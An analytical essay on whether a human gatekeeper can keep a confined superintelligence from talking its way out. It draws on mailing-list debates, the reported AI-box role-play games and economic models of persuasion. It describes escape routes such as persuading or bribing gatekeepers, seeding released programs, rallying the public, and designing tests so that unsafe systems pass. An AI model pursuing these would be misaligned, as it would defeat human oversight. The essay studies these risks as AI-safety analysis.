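# Can human judgement guard against a persuasive superintelligence?

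## The dispute over a human gatekeeper

A superintelligence is an AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. One of the older proposals for handling such a system is confinement, or "boxing". The builders run it on sealed hardware, cut it off from networks and machinery, and leave it one restricted channel, usually text on a screen. A human gatekeeper reads the text, types replies, and has the authority to release the system, widen its access or act on its advice. Hardware failure is a separate problem. The dispute here is over whether the gatekeeper's judgement can hold up in conversation with something much more intelligent.

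In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, posted *AI-Box Experiments* to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in radical future technology. The post presents the disagreement as a dialogue between two unnamed people. One suggests keeping the AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other answers that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one smarter than any human, would just convince them to let it out: "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could do that, and replies, "I can always just say no." The dialogue ends in a wager on a role-played test, the AI-box game. Yudkowsky asked whether the conversation sounded familiar. Members of the list had been having it since at least 1998.

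### The case against relying on a gatekeeper

The critics' argument begins with the fact that people know very little about how a superintelligence would think, while it could learn a great deal about how people think. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that the brain has astonishingly complex machinery for persuasion, and that its defences are suited to the particular ways other humans attack. Such defences leave gaps for a different kind of attacker. He thought it quite likely that a superintelligence that fully understood this machinery could control people like puppets.

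Colin Hales, another contributor to the list, objected that an AI that understood its gatekeeper well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, mostly agreed, but pointed out that some people wanted to train the AI with outside exposure and confine it afterwards. Developers of today's language models work in roughly that order. They train a system on an enormous body of human writing and decide later what access to give it, so Hales's objection mostly no longer applies.

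The next premise is that people have ordinary reactions, such as greed, sympathy and conscience, that a speaker can exploit. In December 1998, Billy Brown listed ways an AI could escape, and Atkins (1998) quoted the list in full in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*. The AI could talk someone into releasing it, or bribe them. It could give away valuable programs that contain seeds of itself. It could win over the public through reporters, or argue in court that it is a person and its owners keep it as a slave, which Brown thought would not be hard because it would be true. Brown added that he had thought of all his objections, including several about software security, in fifteen minutes, and asked what a mind with an IQ of 1,000 would come up with.

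Critics argue that a gatekeeper who refuses to listen to the AI gets no use from it. In a further message, Brown asked what the owners of a sealed AI meant to do with it. They might have it write programs that no human can understand and run them outside the vault, design machines for them to build, or tell them how to solve their political and economic problems. In each case the AI affects the world only because somebody acts on its output. Brown allowed that a merely transhuman system might yield something useful this way, but he expected every output from a superintelligence to be a trap. The philosopher David Chalmers made a related point in 2010 about what he called a "leakproof singularity", in which superintelligent systems develop inside a world that lets no information out. There is little point in running such a world if nothing leaks out, but letting people observe and talk to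 the systems inside already breaks the seal.

An AI's usefulness also creates pressure on the gatekeeper from other people. In a scenario that circulated on a sister mailing list in 2001, a boxed AI never asks for release. It gives each visitor something wonderful, such as a cure, a proof or a mended marriage. The visitors then ask for its release, along with the investors and followers they have gained, and the gatekeeper faces a crowd of sincere, grateful people. This scenario is harder to dismiss than the version in which the AI controls people's minds, because it requires no strange powers.

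The last premise is that the AI does not need to persuade everyone. Fabulich (1998) wrote that it only has to convince a few of us and that "eventually, it will succeed". Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that even one person would be enough, if that person made an opening the AI could widen by other means.

Together, the premises imply that somebody will eventually let the system out. Later academic writers shared the worry but drew a milder conclusion. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), examined "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, and counted the people who talk to them among the weak points. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats confinement as at best a supplement to giving the system safe goals, which allows for using a gatekeeper but not for depending on one.

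Even Yudkowsky thought a gatekeeper's chances depended on how intelligent the machine was. In *Re: purpose of AIs* (1999), he imagined guarding a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence. He thought it "might be a fair fight" if he began absolutely determined to keep it in and was ready to smash the machine at the first sign of anything peculiar in his own mind. He gave himself no chance against a far greater mind. The critics' conclusion therefore also assumes that persuasive power keeps rising with intelligence well past the human level. On the mailing list, they mostly asserted this without supporting it.

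### The case for the gatekeeper

Defenders of a human gatekeeper point out that text on a screen cannot press a key, so the gatekeeper can refuse without winning the argument, finding its flaw or even following it. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player of the AI-box game recalls finding this logic unassailable at the start of the session. However clever the argument, the player had no duty to listen, and the rules allowed stubborn refusal. The player granted that a real superintelligence might manage all sorts of weird tricks, but was confident of resisting a human opponent with two hours. Yudkowsky's protocol lets the gatekeeper resist by "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", as long as the conversation continues.

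In 1998 Brian Atkins defended the institutional version of this, in which a corporation builds a secure facility with no outside connections, keeps the AI in a physically secure room, and sets very strict procedures for the people who deal with it. He thought that should keep the AI in, barring the kind of silly plot device seen on television. Such procedures appeal partly because the decision against release is made before anyone talks to the AI. A guard who follows that rule makes fewer judgements that the AI could sway than one who must weigh each argument on its merits.

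But refusal alone never gives anyone a safe AI they can use. The fuller defence adds two claims about evidence. The first is that a careful reasoner checks what an interested party says and asks for proof that does not depend on the speaker's word. The second is that a safe system, having nothing to hide, can supply better proof than an unsafe one by submitting to tests, opening its workings to inspection and building up a record of good conduct.

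The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, came closest to a working procedure. He suggested that people might create many different AIs, observe how they treat one another in contained environments, and repeatedly select those whose behaviour they judge "moral". Once some of these seemed stably moral, people could release them. This test relies on conduct over time, which is harder to fake than a speech. Yudkowsky replied that any AI people can safely contain is not the sort that anyone need worry about. Hanson conceded much of the point. He wrote that superpowers will evolve from smaller powers, so while only smaller ones are possible, people might try to make those moral in the hope that their descendants inherit some of that morality. The most developed defence on the list is therefore that people should vet AIs early, while they still can, rather than that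 a person could vet a superintelligence.

A test result or a year of good behaviour helps the gatekeeper tell a safe system from an unsafe one only to the extent that the unsafe system would have had more trouble producing it. If an unsafe system can behave perfectly until its release, a good record is almost no evidence of safety. Under the rules of the AI-box game, the person playing the AI supplies the results of every test, and even decides what the gatekeeper sees on examining the source code, on the assumption that an advanced enough AI could rewrite it. A defender of human judgement can fairly reject that assumption outside the game, where the gatekeeper's colleagues might run checks with tools the system has never touched. The defence depends on such tools working on a superintelligence, and whether they could is an open engineering question.

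### Two tasks under one name

Much of the disagreement persists because "guarding the AI" covers two tasks. The refusal task is to keep saying "no" whatever the system says. The discrimination task is to say "yes" to safe systems and sound proposals, and "no" to unsafe ones. A gatekeeper can err by approving something unsafe (a false release) or by rejecting something safe (a false refusal).

In the 2002 dialogue, the first speaker begins with discrimination (keep the AI in until the programmers are convinced that it is safe) and retreats under pressure to refusal (always say no). Yudkowsky had seen real people make the same shift. In a July 2002 reply to Michael Wiik, who thought the games proved nothing, he described people who proposed to release an AI once it had convinced them it was "Friendly", his word for reliably benevolent. When he objected that it could manipulate them, they said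 that nothing could convince them if they did not want to be convinced. These positions are hard to reconcile, because people whom nothing can convince would never release the AI under their own plan.

The critics also blur the difference between discrimination and refusal. Brown's point about usefulness bears on discrimination, since it shows how hard it is to accept help from a superintelligence without also accepting a trap. It does little to show that a person determined to refuse everything would give in. For that, the critics need the bolder claim that such an AI can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, which Yudkowsky calls a "very strong claim" in his protocol. Evidence that people are bad at telling true speakers from false ones supports only the claim about discrimination. Similarly, evidence that stubborn people stay stubborn supports the defenders on refusal but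 doesn't show whether those people could pick out a safe AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 candidate systems are safe. A gatekeeper who always refuses releases no unsafe systems but wrongly refuses all 90 safe ones, so the owners get no use from any of them. A gatekeeper who approves 95% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones wrongly refuses only four or five, but releases one that is dangerous. If that one is a superintelligence, the second gatekeeper's results could be far worse than the first's. Always refusing is therefore a coherent policy, and perhaps the right one, but anyone who adopts it has given up on the proposal to let a person decide after talking to the system.

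A gatekeeper who would never let the AI out may still have to decide every day whether to run a program or trust a design it produced, and these smaller decisions raise the same difficulty as the decision to release it. The AI-box protocol leaves them out, because the AI does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

### What counts as persuasion, and what as manipulation

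The gatekeeper's two tasks call for different attitudes to argument, so the kind of influence matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives workable definitions. Persuasion is the broad category, covering any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader's goals are transparent, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The study treats coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and nudging, which changes how choices are laid out,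 separately.

Brown's list seems to mix different kinds of influence. The gift with a hidden seed is deception. The slavery argument might be entirely rational persuasion if the system really were a person. An openly offered bribe fits neither category well, because it gives the gatekeeper a motive to release the AI without changing their beliefs about its safety.

Yudkowsky's message of 1999 is a good test of the distinction. He expected to withstand direct argument, but worried that covert influence, in steps too small to notice, would remove his determination to destroy the AI before he realised he was losing it. That is manipulation in the DeepMind sense. But he also wrote, perhaps surprisingly to readers of his later work, that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, "because I'm its friend", and that anyone who did not just smash the box would probably reason their way to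 the same conclusion. A gatekeeper who releases a system on those grounds has not been manipulated, but the release could still be a mistake. A filter that caught every manipulative message would not prevent it.

The difference between good reasons and tricks hardly matters to a gatekeeper who always refuses, because they ignore both. A gatekeeper who tries to judge the arguments has to stay open to good reasons while resisting tricks, and the AI may understand the difference better than they do. Researchers also have trouble telling the two apart in experiments. Akbulut and colleagues call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because either good reasons or tricks may have changed someone's beliefs after a conversation.

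### How robust is robust enough?

Suppose an unsafe system has only a 1% chance of persuading a very good gatekeeper to release it in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one false release in *n* of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at the 69th conversation. A gatekeeper who consults the system twice every working day has about 500 conversations in a year, and the chance over that many is roughly 99%. Cutting the risk per conversation to 0.1% still leaves a chance of about 39%. To keep the chance over 500 conversations below 1%, the gatekeeper would have to fail no more than about once in 50,000 conversations.

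Fabulich's "eventually" makes the same point as this calculation. The gatekeeper can reverse a refusal later, but a release may be permanent, so 499 successes do not make up for a single failure. Yudkowsky raised the same concern in 1998, when he doubted that any sane person would "bet the planet on everything going right".

The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. The 1% might instead be the share of people who give way under this kind of pressure, while everyone else never does. A single gatekeeper drawn at random would then carry a 1% risk however many times the system tried, but with 500 gatekeepers, each able to open the box alone, the risk would return to 99%. The arithmetic could also understate the risk. A system that remembers its failures may do better on the four-hundredth attempt than on the first, and a gatekeeper who has talked to it for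 a year may have come to like it.

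## Role-played tests: the AI-box games

The 1% in that calculation was invented, because nobody knows how often a resolute gatekeeper gives way. Some people have tried to find out by role-playing the conversation. In an AI-box game, one person plays a confined superintelligence, another plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange text for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release the AI.

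Yudkowsky played the first two games in 2002 with no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He wrote the full protocol after the second game, and he says in it that he had already followed its limits on the AI side in both. He wasn't trying to design a balanced contest. When Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Thinking Inside the Box*, considered trying the game with his role-playing group, Yudkowsky replied that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning. In the experiment, finding that the AI side had no chance would have been a valid answer to the question.

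### What each side may do

Several features of the game help the gatekeeper. The opponent is only human and may not bring in anything from the real world. The AI can promise any reward within the game, but the person playing it can't offer to pay $100 afterwards or send someone to make threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count as a win. The gatekeeper may drop out of character and has the final say in any dispute about the rules. A real superintelligence would face none of these limits, and could offer real rewards and keep talking for years.

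Other rules help the AI side. The person playing the AI may lie freely, and even a phone call outside the game to assure the gatekeeper that the AI is honest may be a tactic. The gatekeeper must stay in the conversation and engage with the AI, may not talk to friends, and alone decides whether to release it. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told that a week has passed. One who demands a cure for cancer is told that the AI has supplied it, and the game treats this as true. The gatekeeper also cannot arrange to destroy the hardware at the AI's first plea for freedom, at least until the minimum time is up. The game therefore prevents the gatekeeper from sleeping on the decision, asking a colleague or testing the claim, as a careful person in a real laboratory would want to do.

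The game tests only whether the gatekeeper can refuse to release the AI. The AI side wins if the gatekeeper releases it, whether the imaginary system is safe or dangerous, and the gatekeeper gets no credit for recognising a safe one.

### The reported games

In March 2002 Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, released the AI. David McFadzean knew this when he agreed to play in July, but still couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to change his mind. He also released it, after about four hours. Yudkowsky explained that the gatekeeper must listen for at least two hours, and that the AI side may continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps listening.

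Yudkowsky described three further games in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped playing. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote.

Tuxedage, a member of the LessWrong forum, wrote the fullest later record in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) and related posts. The table below lists these games alongside Yudkowsky's and one from 2024.

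| AI side | Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Release |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Release |
| Yudkowsky | Not named in his essay | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars | Release |
| Yudkowsky | Not named in his essay | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars | Refusal |
| Yudkowsky | Not named in his essay | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars | Refusal |
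| Tuxedage | Leotal | January 2013 | Not stated | Refusal |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | Not stated | AI side conceded |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | $20 to play, $40 on release | Release |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 on release | Refusal |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 on release | Refusal |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | After September 2013 | Not stated | Release |
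| Ra | Datawitch | 2024 | None | Release |

Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI. The final record Tuxedage gives, "3 wins and 3 losses", also counts a win as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, who gave up after an hour and twenty minutes.

According to Tuxedage, SoundLogic had won every game he had played as gatekeeper before the one in which he released the AI, and had put Tuxedage's chance of beating him at 1%, or 10% once he had heard about previous games. When a reader later asked whether he stood by the release, SoundLogic answered that, after a fair bit of thought, he did not. The conversation had led him to release the AI without leaving him with a reason he could still accept afterwards.

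The two people who beat Tuxedage in September 2013 were less sure of themselves afterwards. Before playing, Alexei gave the AI side a 2% chance of winning, and the other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, gave it less than 1%. Afterwards, Alexei believed he would have lost under the original rules, and the other gatekeeper thought there had been a large chance of giving in. Each had paid $300 to play, though, and Tuxedage wondered whether that was partly why they were impressed.

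Alexei negotiated a change to the rules before his game. Normally the AI side decides the facts of the imaginary world, including how carefully the AI's builders worked. Alexei took over that power, so he could declare that the builders had ignored safety. The change may have helped him, but the anonymous gatekeeper held out for five hours without it.

### Secrecy

Under the protocol, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky did not want readers going through a transcript and saying, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." An argument aimed at one gatekeeper may look weak to someone else, who then concludes that they are safe, although a different argument might have persuaded them. Privacy also affects how people play. Datawitch, who described the 2024 game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, thought the conversation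 would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it. One reader pointed out that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a huge incentive to refuse, to avoid being known as the sucker who let the AI out.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check what happened. Another reader of that post objected that a report alone is rather little evidence that a release took place. The gatekeeper might have taken a bribe to report one, or might have decided that a story about an escaped AI would benefit the public.

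Michael Wiik raised a similar doubt in 2002, asking what would stop the person playing the AI from lying about the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper must announce the release, so the AI player cannot cheat alone. "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself," he wrote. This answer addresses a dishonest AI player, but it helps less if both players want the same result, and many people on these forums already believed that confinement would fail.

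As a partial remedy, Tuxedage let a third person read the logs. Leotal read the game against SoundLogic, and Alexei read the first one against an anonymous gatekeeper. Both confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. But both readers were former opponents from the same small community, and Tuxedage called Leotal only "sorta independent". Their confirmation makes outright invention less likely, but it doesn't show how hard the gatekeeper tried.

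Hal Finney, another subscriber to the mailing list, had asked about this in July 2002. He wanted to know what the gatekeepers imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that before the game, other people question the gatekeeper in public and supply reasons for refusing to let the AI out. The game could stay secret, but everyone would know how firm the gatekeeper's position had been at the start. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it the next time he set up a game.

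### How much weight the results can bear

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide, based on their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence.

The small sample supports his caution. Three releases in five games give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95% for the true release rate. Adding the five games Tuxedage played as the AI makes it five releases in ten, which narrows the interval only to about 19% to 81%. Both calculations also wrongly treat the games as independent draws from a single population of gatekeepers. Between them, two people played the AI in all ten games, learned as they went, and decided for themselves when to stop.

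Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem. Half of the games in the table ended in release, but Tuxedage thought in 2013 that AI wins were "definitely the exception rather than the norm" among the many games people had played. In the comments on Datawitch's post, one reader said they had won as gatekeeper and wondered whether people don't report wins they expected. Another recalled winning easily in about 2015.

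Unreported games can badly distort the apparent release rate. Suppose one game in 20 ends in release, and players write up every release but only a tenth of the refusals. Out of 1,000 games, readers would see 50 releases and 95 refusals, and might conclude that gatekeepers lose about a third of the time.

Unverified stories can also push the estimate up. One reader of Tuxedage's post remembered a series of games by a single person in which all but one of the gatekeepers released the AI. The reader described their memory as "extremely fallible", so the series can't be counted.

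The gatekeepers in the table were volunteers, and none was a trained guard whose job depended on refusing. After the 2002 games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated confinement and said they could not imagine losing. Perhaps such people are overconfident and so easier to surprise. They may also be more willing than most to follow a strange argument, which is common among people on forums about superintelligence. Tuxedage chose the September 2013 opponents by taking the highest bids.

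The players also faced no real danger. A critic of the 2024 game pointed out that Datawitch knew releasing Ra would not unleash a hostile superintelligence, and asked how the result could predict what Datawitch would do if that were a real risk. Datawitch replied that the stakes were lower but the gatekeeper's job was also much easier, since the game lasted a few hours and the opponent was a person. Both points seem partly right, and nobody knows how far they offset each other.

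Money is a weak substitute for danger, but it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after being persuaded within the story. Both of Yudkowsky's opponents with $10 or $20 at stake released the AI, compared with one of the three who had thousands at stake. Tuxedage's games with SoundLogic, Alexei and the first anonymous gatekeeper fit the same pattern. This is limited evidence, because even if the stakes made no difference, there would be a 30% chance that both of Yudkowsky's losses fell among the three high-stakes games. His later opponents also struck him as curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so the stakes were not the only difference.

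These problems matter much less for one claim defenders had made, that nobody who had firmly resolved to refuse could be talked out of it. A single genuine counterexample refutes this claim, however many refusals went unreported. So unless every reported release was staged or half-hearted, it is false. McFadzean, SoundLogic and Datawitch all expected to hold out, but each gave way to another human within hours. Alexei, who won, concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade him had been a terrible way to estimate whether one existed.

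This result is narrower than the critics wanted. Many gatekeepers refused to let the AI out, some for five hours or more against an experienced opponent, so the games don't show that giving way is inevitable or even usual. Humans playing the AI sometimes succeeded, which suggests that a superintelligence might do better, but the games don't show how much better.

The games don't show how often gatekeepers give way, and they provide almost no evidence about gatekeepers who work under better procedures. Yudkowsky listed some variants that nobody had tried, including one in which a committee must agree before any release, but said he had no time to run them. Under Datawitch's post, a reader who was sure of holding out offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 with anyone willing to play the AI, and a second reader offered similar odds. At those odds, the AI player would profit on average if the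 chance of success were above one in eleven. A few dozen such games, announced in advance and reported whatever the result, would provide far better evidence of how often people give way than everything in the table.

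## What formal models say about listening to an interested speaker

The gatekeepers in the AI-box games had ordinary human weaknesses, so it is hard to tell whether they gave way because of those weaknesses or because the job is so difficult. Economists have studied a listener without these weaknesses, called "Bayesian" after Bayes's rule for updating probabilities. This listener starts with a probability that something is true (the prior), updates it correctly on everything they learn, and never gets tired, flattered or frightened. If even this listener gains little from an interested speaker, a human gatekeeper can't solve the problem just by reasoning better.

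### When talk costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and can say anything without penalty. Economists call this "cheap talk". Suppose a safe system and an unsafe one are both trying to get released, and either can type anything. If some sentence made release more likely, both would type it. A gatekeeper who knows this can't treat the sentence as evidence of safety, so they keep their earlier estimate of how likely the system is to be safe. Game theorists call this outcome "babbling", because the speaker might as well have typed random letters.

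A superintelligence would do no better here than a much simpler system, because the gatekeeper's reason for ignoring its words doesn't depend on how clever they are. But a gatekeeper who relies only on a prior belief won't always refuse. If the gatekeeper is already 95% sure that a system is safe, and requires only 90%, they will release it before it has typed anything.

The result also depends on what the speaker wants. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If their interests are exactly opposed, they can do no better than "babbling", in which the messages carry no information. Crawford and Sobel analysed the cases in between, where the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

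For example, suppose a confined system advises on how much computing power a job needs, from 0 to 100 units, and always wants 10 units more than the gatekeeper would choose. Suppose also that every level of need is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the error. The most the system can credibly report is whether the job needs more or less than 30 units. The gatekeeper then supplies 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true need is exactly 30, the system would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the gatekeeper believed more precise reports, the system would exaggerate. If the system wanted 25 or more extra units, the gatekeeper could learn nothing from it. So a gatekeeper can expect rough guidance from a system with slightly different aims, but only if they know roughly how its aims differ from their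 own.

Speakers often do have a reason not to lie, because lies are hard to keep consistent or because people punish them. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, described a continuum from cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, to settings where they can withhold information but cannot lie. A human fraudster has to remember what they told each victim and may go to prison. A superintelligence might find it easy to keep its lies consistent, and it is unclear what would deter it from lying unless its builders can catch it and shut it down.

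### When the speaker designs the test

Even when a listener asks for evidence, the obvious remedy for cheap talk, an interested party can gain a lot by choosing what evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the full results to a judge. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and has planned the investigation to get one. She starts out believing that 30% of defendants are guilty and makes no mistakes in weighing the evidence, but she still convicts 60% of them.

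The same numbers apply to a gatekeeper. Take 100 systems, of which 30 are safe, and a gatekeeper who releases any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the gatekeeper releases none of them. With a perfect test, the gatekeeper releases the 30 safe ones. A test designer who wants as many releases as possible chooses a worse test, which passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the systems that pass are safe, so a pass raises the gatekeeper's confidence to exactly 50%. The gatekeeper therefore releases all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

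Bayes's rule requires only that the gatekeeper's possible beliefs after the test, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the prior. Here, confidence that the system is safe falls to zero 40% of the time and rises to 50% the other 60%, which averages 30%. The designer gains nothing if the gatekeeper keeps some confidence in a system that fails, or has more confidence in one that passes than release requires. Under the designer's best test, therefore, failing proves that the system is dangerous, and passing raises confidence just enough for release.

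This also limits how often the gatekeeper can release a system. The maximum is the prior divided by the required confidence, which here is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a speaker gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same listener, so no speaker, however intelligent, could push a perfect Bayesian past this limit. The table below shows how the limit changes with the required confidence, for 10,000 systems of which 3,000 are safe.

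| Confidence required | Share of unsafe systems that pass | Systems released | False releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 4.8% | 3,333 | 333 |
| 99% | 0.43% | 3,030 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 0.043% | 3,003 | 3 |

At a 99% threshold, the gatekeeper releases about 30.3% of all systems, and false releases make up about 0.3% of all systems. Raising the threshold blocks no safe systems, because a designer who wants releases responds by making the test better. That is a strong argument for strict thresholds, provided the designer can build a better test. If nobody knows how to build a test that passes fewer than one unsafe system in 20, a gatekeeper who insists on 99% will release nothing.

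Over 500 independent cases, a 0.3% rate still gives about a 78% chance of at least one false release. To keep that chance below 1%, the gatekeeper would have to require about 99.993% confidence.

The gatekeeper may also gain nothing from the test, because the designer gets all the benefit by making it only just good enough to act on. With the 50% bar, someone who refuses every system decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100. Someone who follows the test also gets 70 right, by refusing 40 unsafe systems and releasing 30 safe ones. The gatekeeper still gains nothing with a 99% bar, if they set it there because a false release is 99 times as bad as a false refusal. The harm from the few false releases then exactly cancels the benefit of releasing the safe systems.

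The gatekeeper can recover some of that value by committing in advance to a stricter threshold than the possible losses alone justify. If those losses justify requiring 99% confidence that a system is safe and the gatekeeper requires 99.9%, the designer has to supply a test that cuts the expected harm to about a tenth of the loss from refusing every system. But the gatekeeper must be willing to refuse a system at 99.5%, even though releasing it looks like the better choice. This is one theoretical reason to prefer a fixed rule to judgement in the moment.

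A second, independent check may help less than expected. Suppose the gatekeeper has a private test that passes every safe system and catches half of the unsafe ones. If the designer doesn't know about the test, it cuts the 30 false releases in the first example to 15. A designer who does know will loosen the main test until it passes 60 unsafe systems instead of 30. The private test then catches half of those, leaving 30 false releases again. So the value of the check depends on whether the designer can anticipate it, as well as on its accuracy.

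### What the gatekeeper must know about the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the listener sees both the design of the test and its true result. In the AI-box game, the person playing the AI makes up the results, so a "test" is just more cheap talk. Outside the game, the gatekeeper might know the design well but not perfectly, and small doubts matter a great deal when the gatekeeper requires high confidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that unsafe systems have found a way to pass every time. Even if the test is otherwise perfect, a pass can't raise the gatekeeper's confidence above about 97.7%. A gatekeeper who requires 99% should refuse, and one who overlooks the doubt will release a system without enough evidence.

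The gatekeeper's prior can also be wrong. If the gatekeeper believes that 30 systems in 100 are safe but only 3 are, the test from the first example passes 3 safe systems and about 42 unsafe ones, so about 93% of the systems released are unsafe. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the true share.

Another difference is that the prosecutor chooses the investigation before learning whether the defendant is guilty, whereas a confined AI may already know whether it is safe. Its choice of test would then be evidence about its safety. The model probably fits a developer better, since a company may want to release a product without knowing whether it is safe, and can decide which evaluations to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of committing to a test include medical trials, whose designers must register them publicly before enrolling anyone. A developer could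 likewise publish an evaluation's design in advance and let outsiders report the result. This would prevent the company from hiding a bad result, though it could still choose an easy test.

### When silence counts against the speaker

One result from economics is more encouraging for the defenders' hope that safe systems can supply better proof than unsafe ones. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. In equilibrium, buyers assume anything he withholds is unfavourable.

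That assumption leads systems to reveal information step by step. Suppose that each system has a certified safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and can show its score or hide it. If the gatekeeper assumes that a hidden score is 3, the average, systems that score 4 or 5 will show theirs. The hidden scores now average 2, so systems that score 3 show theirs as well. The average then falls to 1.5, so systems that score 2 do the same. Only systems that score 1 have nothing to gain by showing their scores, so the gatekeeper can infer that any score still hidden is a 1.

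*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a listener needs several competing speakers to get all the relevant information. It finds that one speaker may be enough if the listener is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the speaker wants. If the listener lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition doesn't generally solve the problem, but it can help when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Proposals to have two AIs debate each other rely on the AIs having such opposed interests.

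A gatekeeper could meet some of these conditions. Reading silence sceptically takes only discipline, and assuming that every system wants release is a reasonable simplification. A gatekeeper can also verify some claims, by running a program on test cases or using software to check a formal proof. But no one has an equivalent check for the most important kind of claim, such as "I will still share your aims after you release me".

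The outcome also depends on whether safe systems can prove they are safe. The unravelling argument works because the gatekeeper knows that every system has a score. Suppose instead that 30 of 100 systems are safe, only half of those can prove it, and no unsafe system can fake the proof. The gatekeeper releases the 15 with proof and refuses the other 85, because only 15 of those, about 18%, are safe. This produces no false releases and 15 false refusals, which is much better than the designed test when mistakes are irreversible. But if nobody knows what proof of safety would look like, no system can offer it, and the sceptical gatekeeper again refuses them all.

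### Arguments that are cheaper to make than to check

A perfect Bayesian already knows everything that follows from what they know, so they learn nothing from an argument that only draws out those consequences. People have to work the consequences out, and a speaker can help or mislead them along the way.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a huge number may take enormous effort, but anyone with a calculator that handles large numbers can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. A gatekeeper can therefore accept such an answer from a system they don't trust at all. An argument that a system is safe, or that a policy will turn out well, is rarely this easy to check. A single hidden flaw can undermine a 200-step argument, and a gatekeeper with time to check 20 steps at random has only a 10% chance of checking the flawed one. Even then,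 they may not recognise the flaw.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a policy for this situation in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books propose a radically different history of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped by reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so at least some had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professional archaeologists believe, and if someone shows him a brilliant argument against it, he agrees that it makes sense and refuses to change his mind.

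Alexander defended this as correct Bayesian reasoning in a later repost of the essay. If false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". The gatekeeper facing cheap talk also learns nothing from the message, though here the safe and unsafe systems share the ability to make a convincing case. This is nearly right even if true arguments are somewhat more convincing than false ones. If true arguments convince a gatekeeper 90% of the time and false ones 80%, hearing a convincing argument should raise a belief of 30% only to about 32.5%.

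A gatekeeper who can't find a flaw in an AI's argument can still be right to refuse if they have good reason to think they would miss one.

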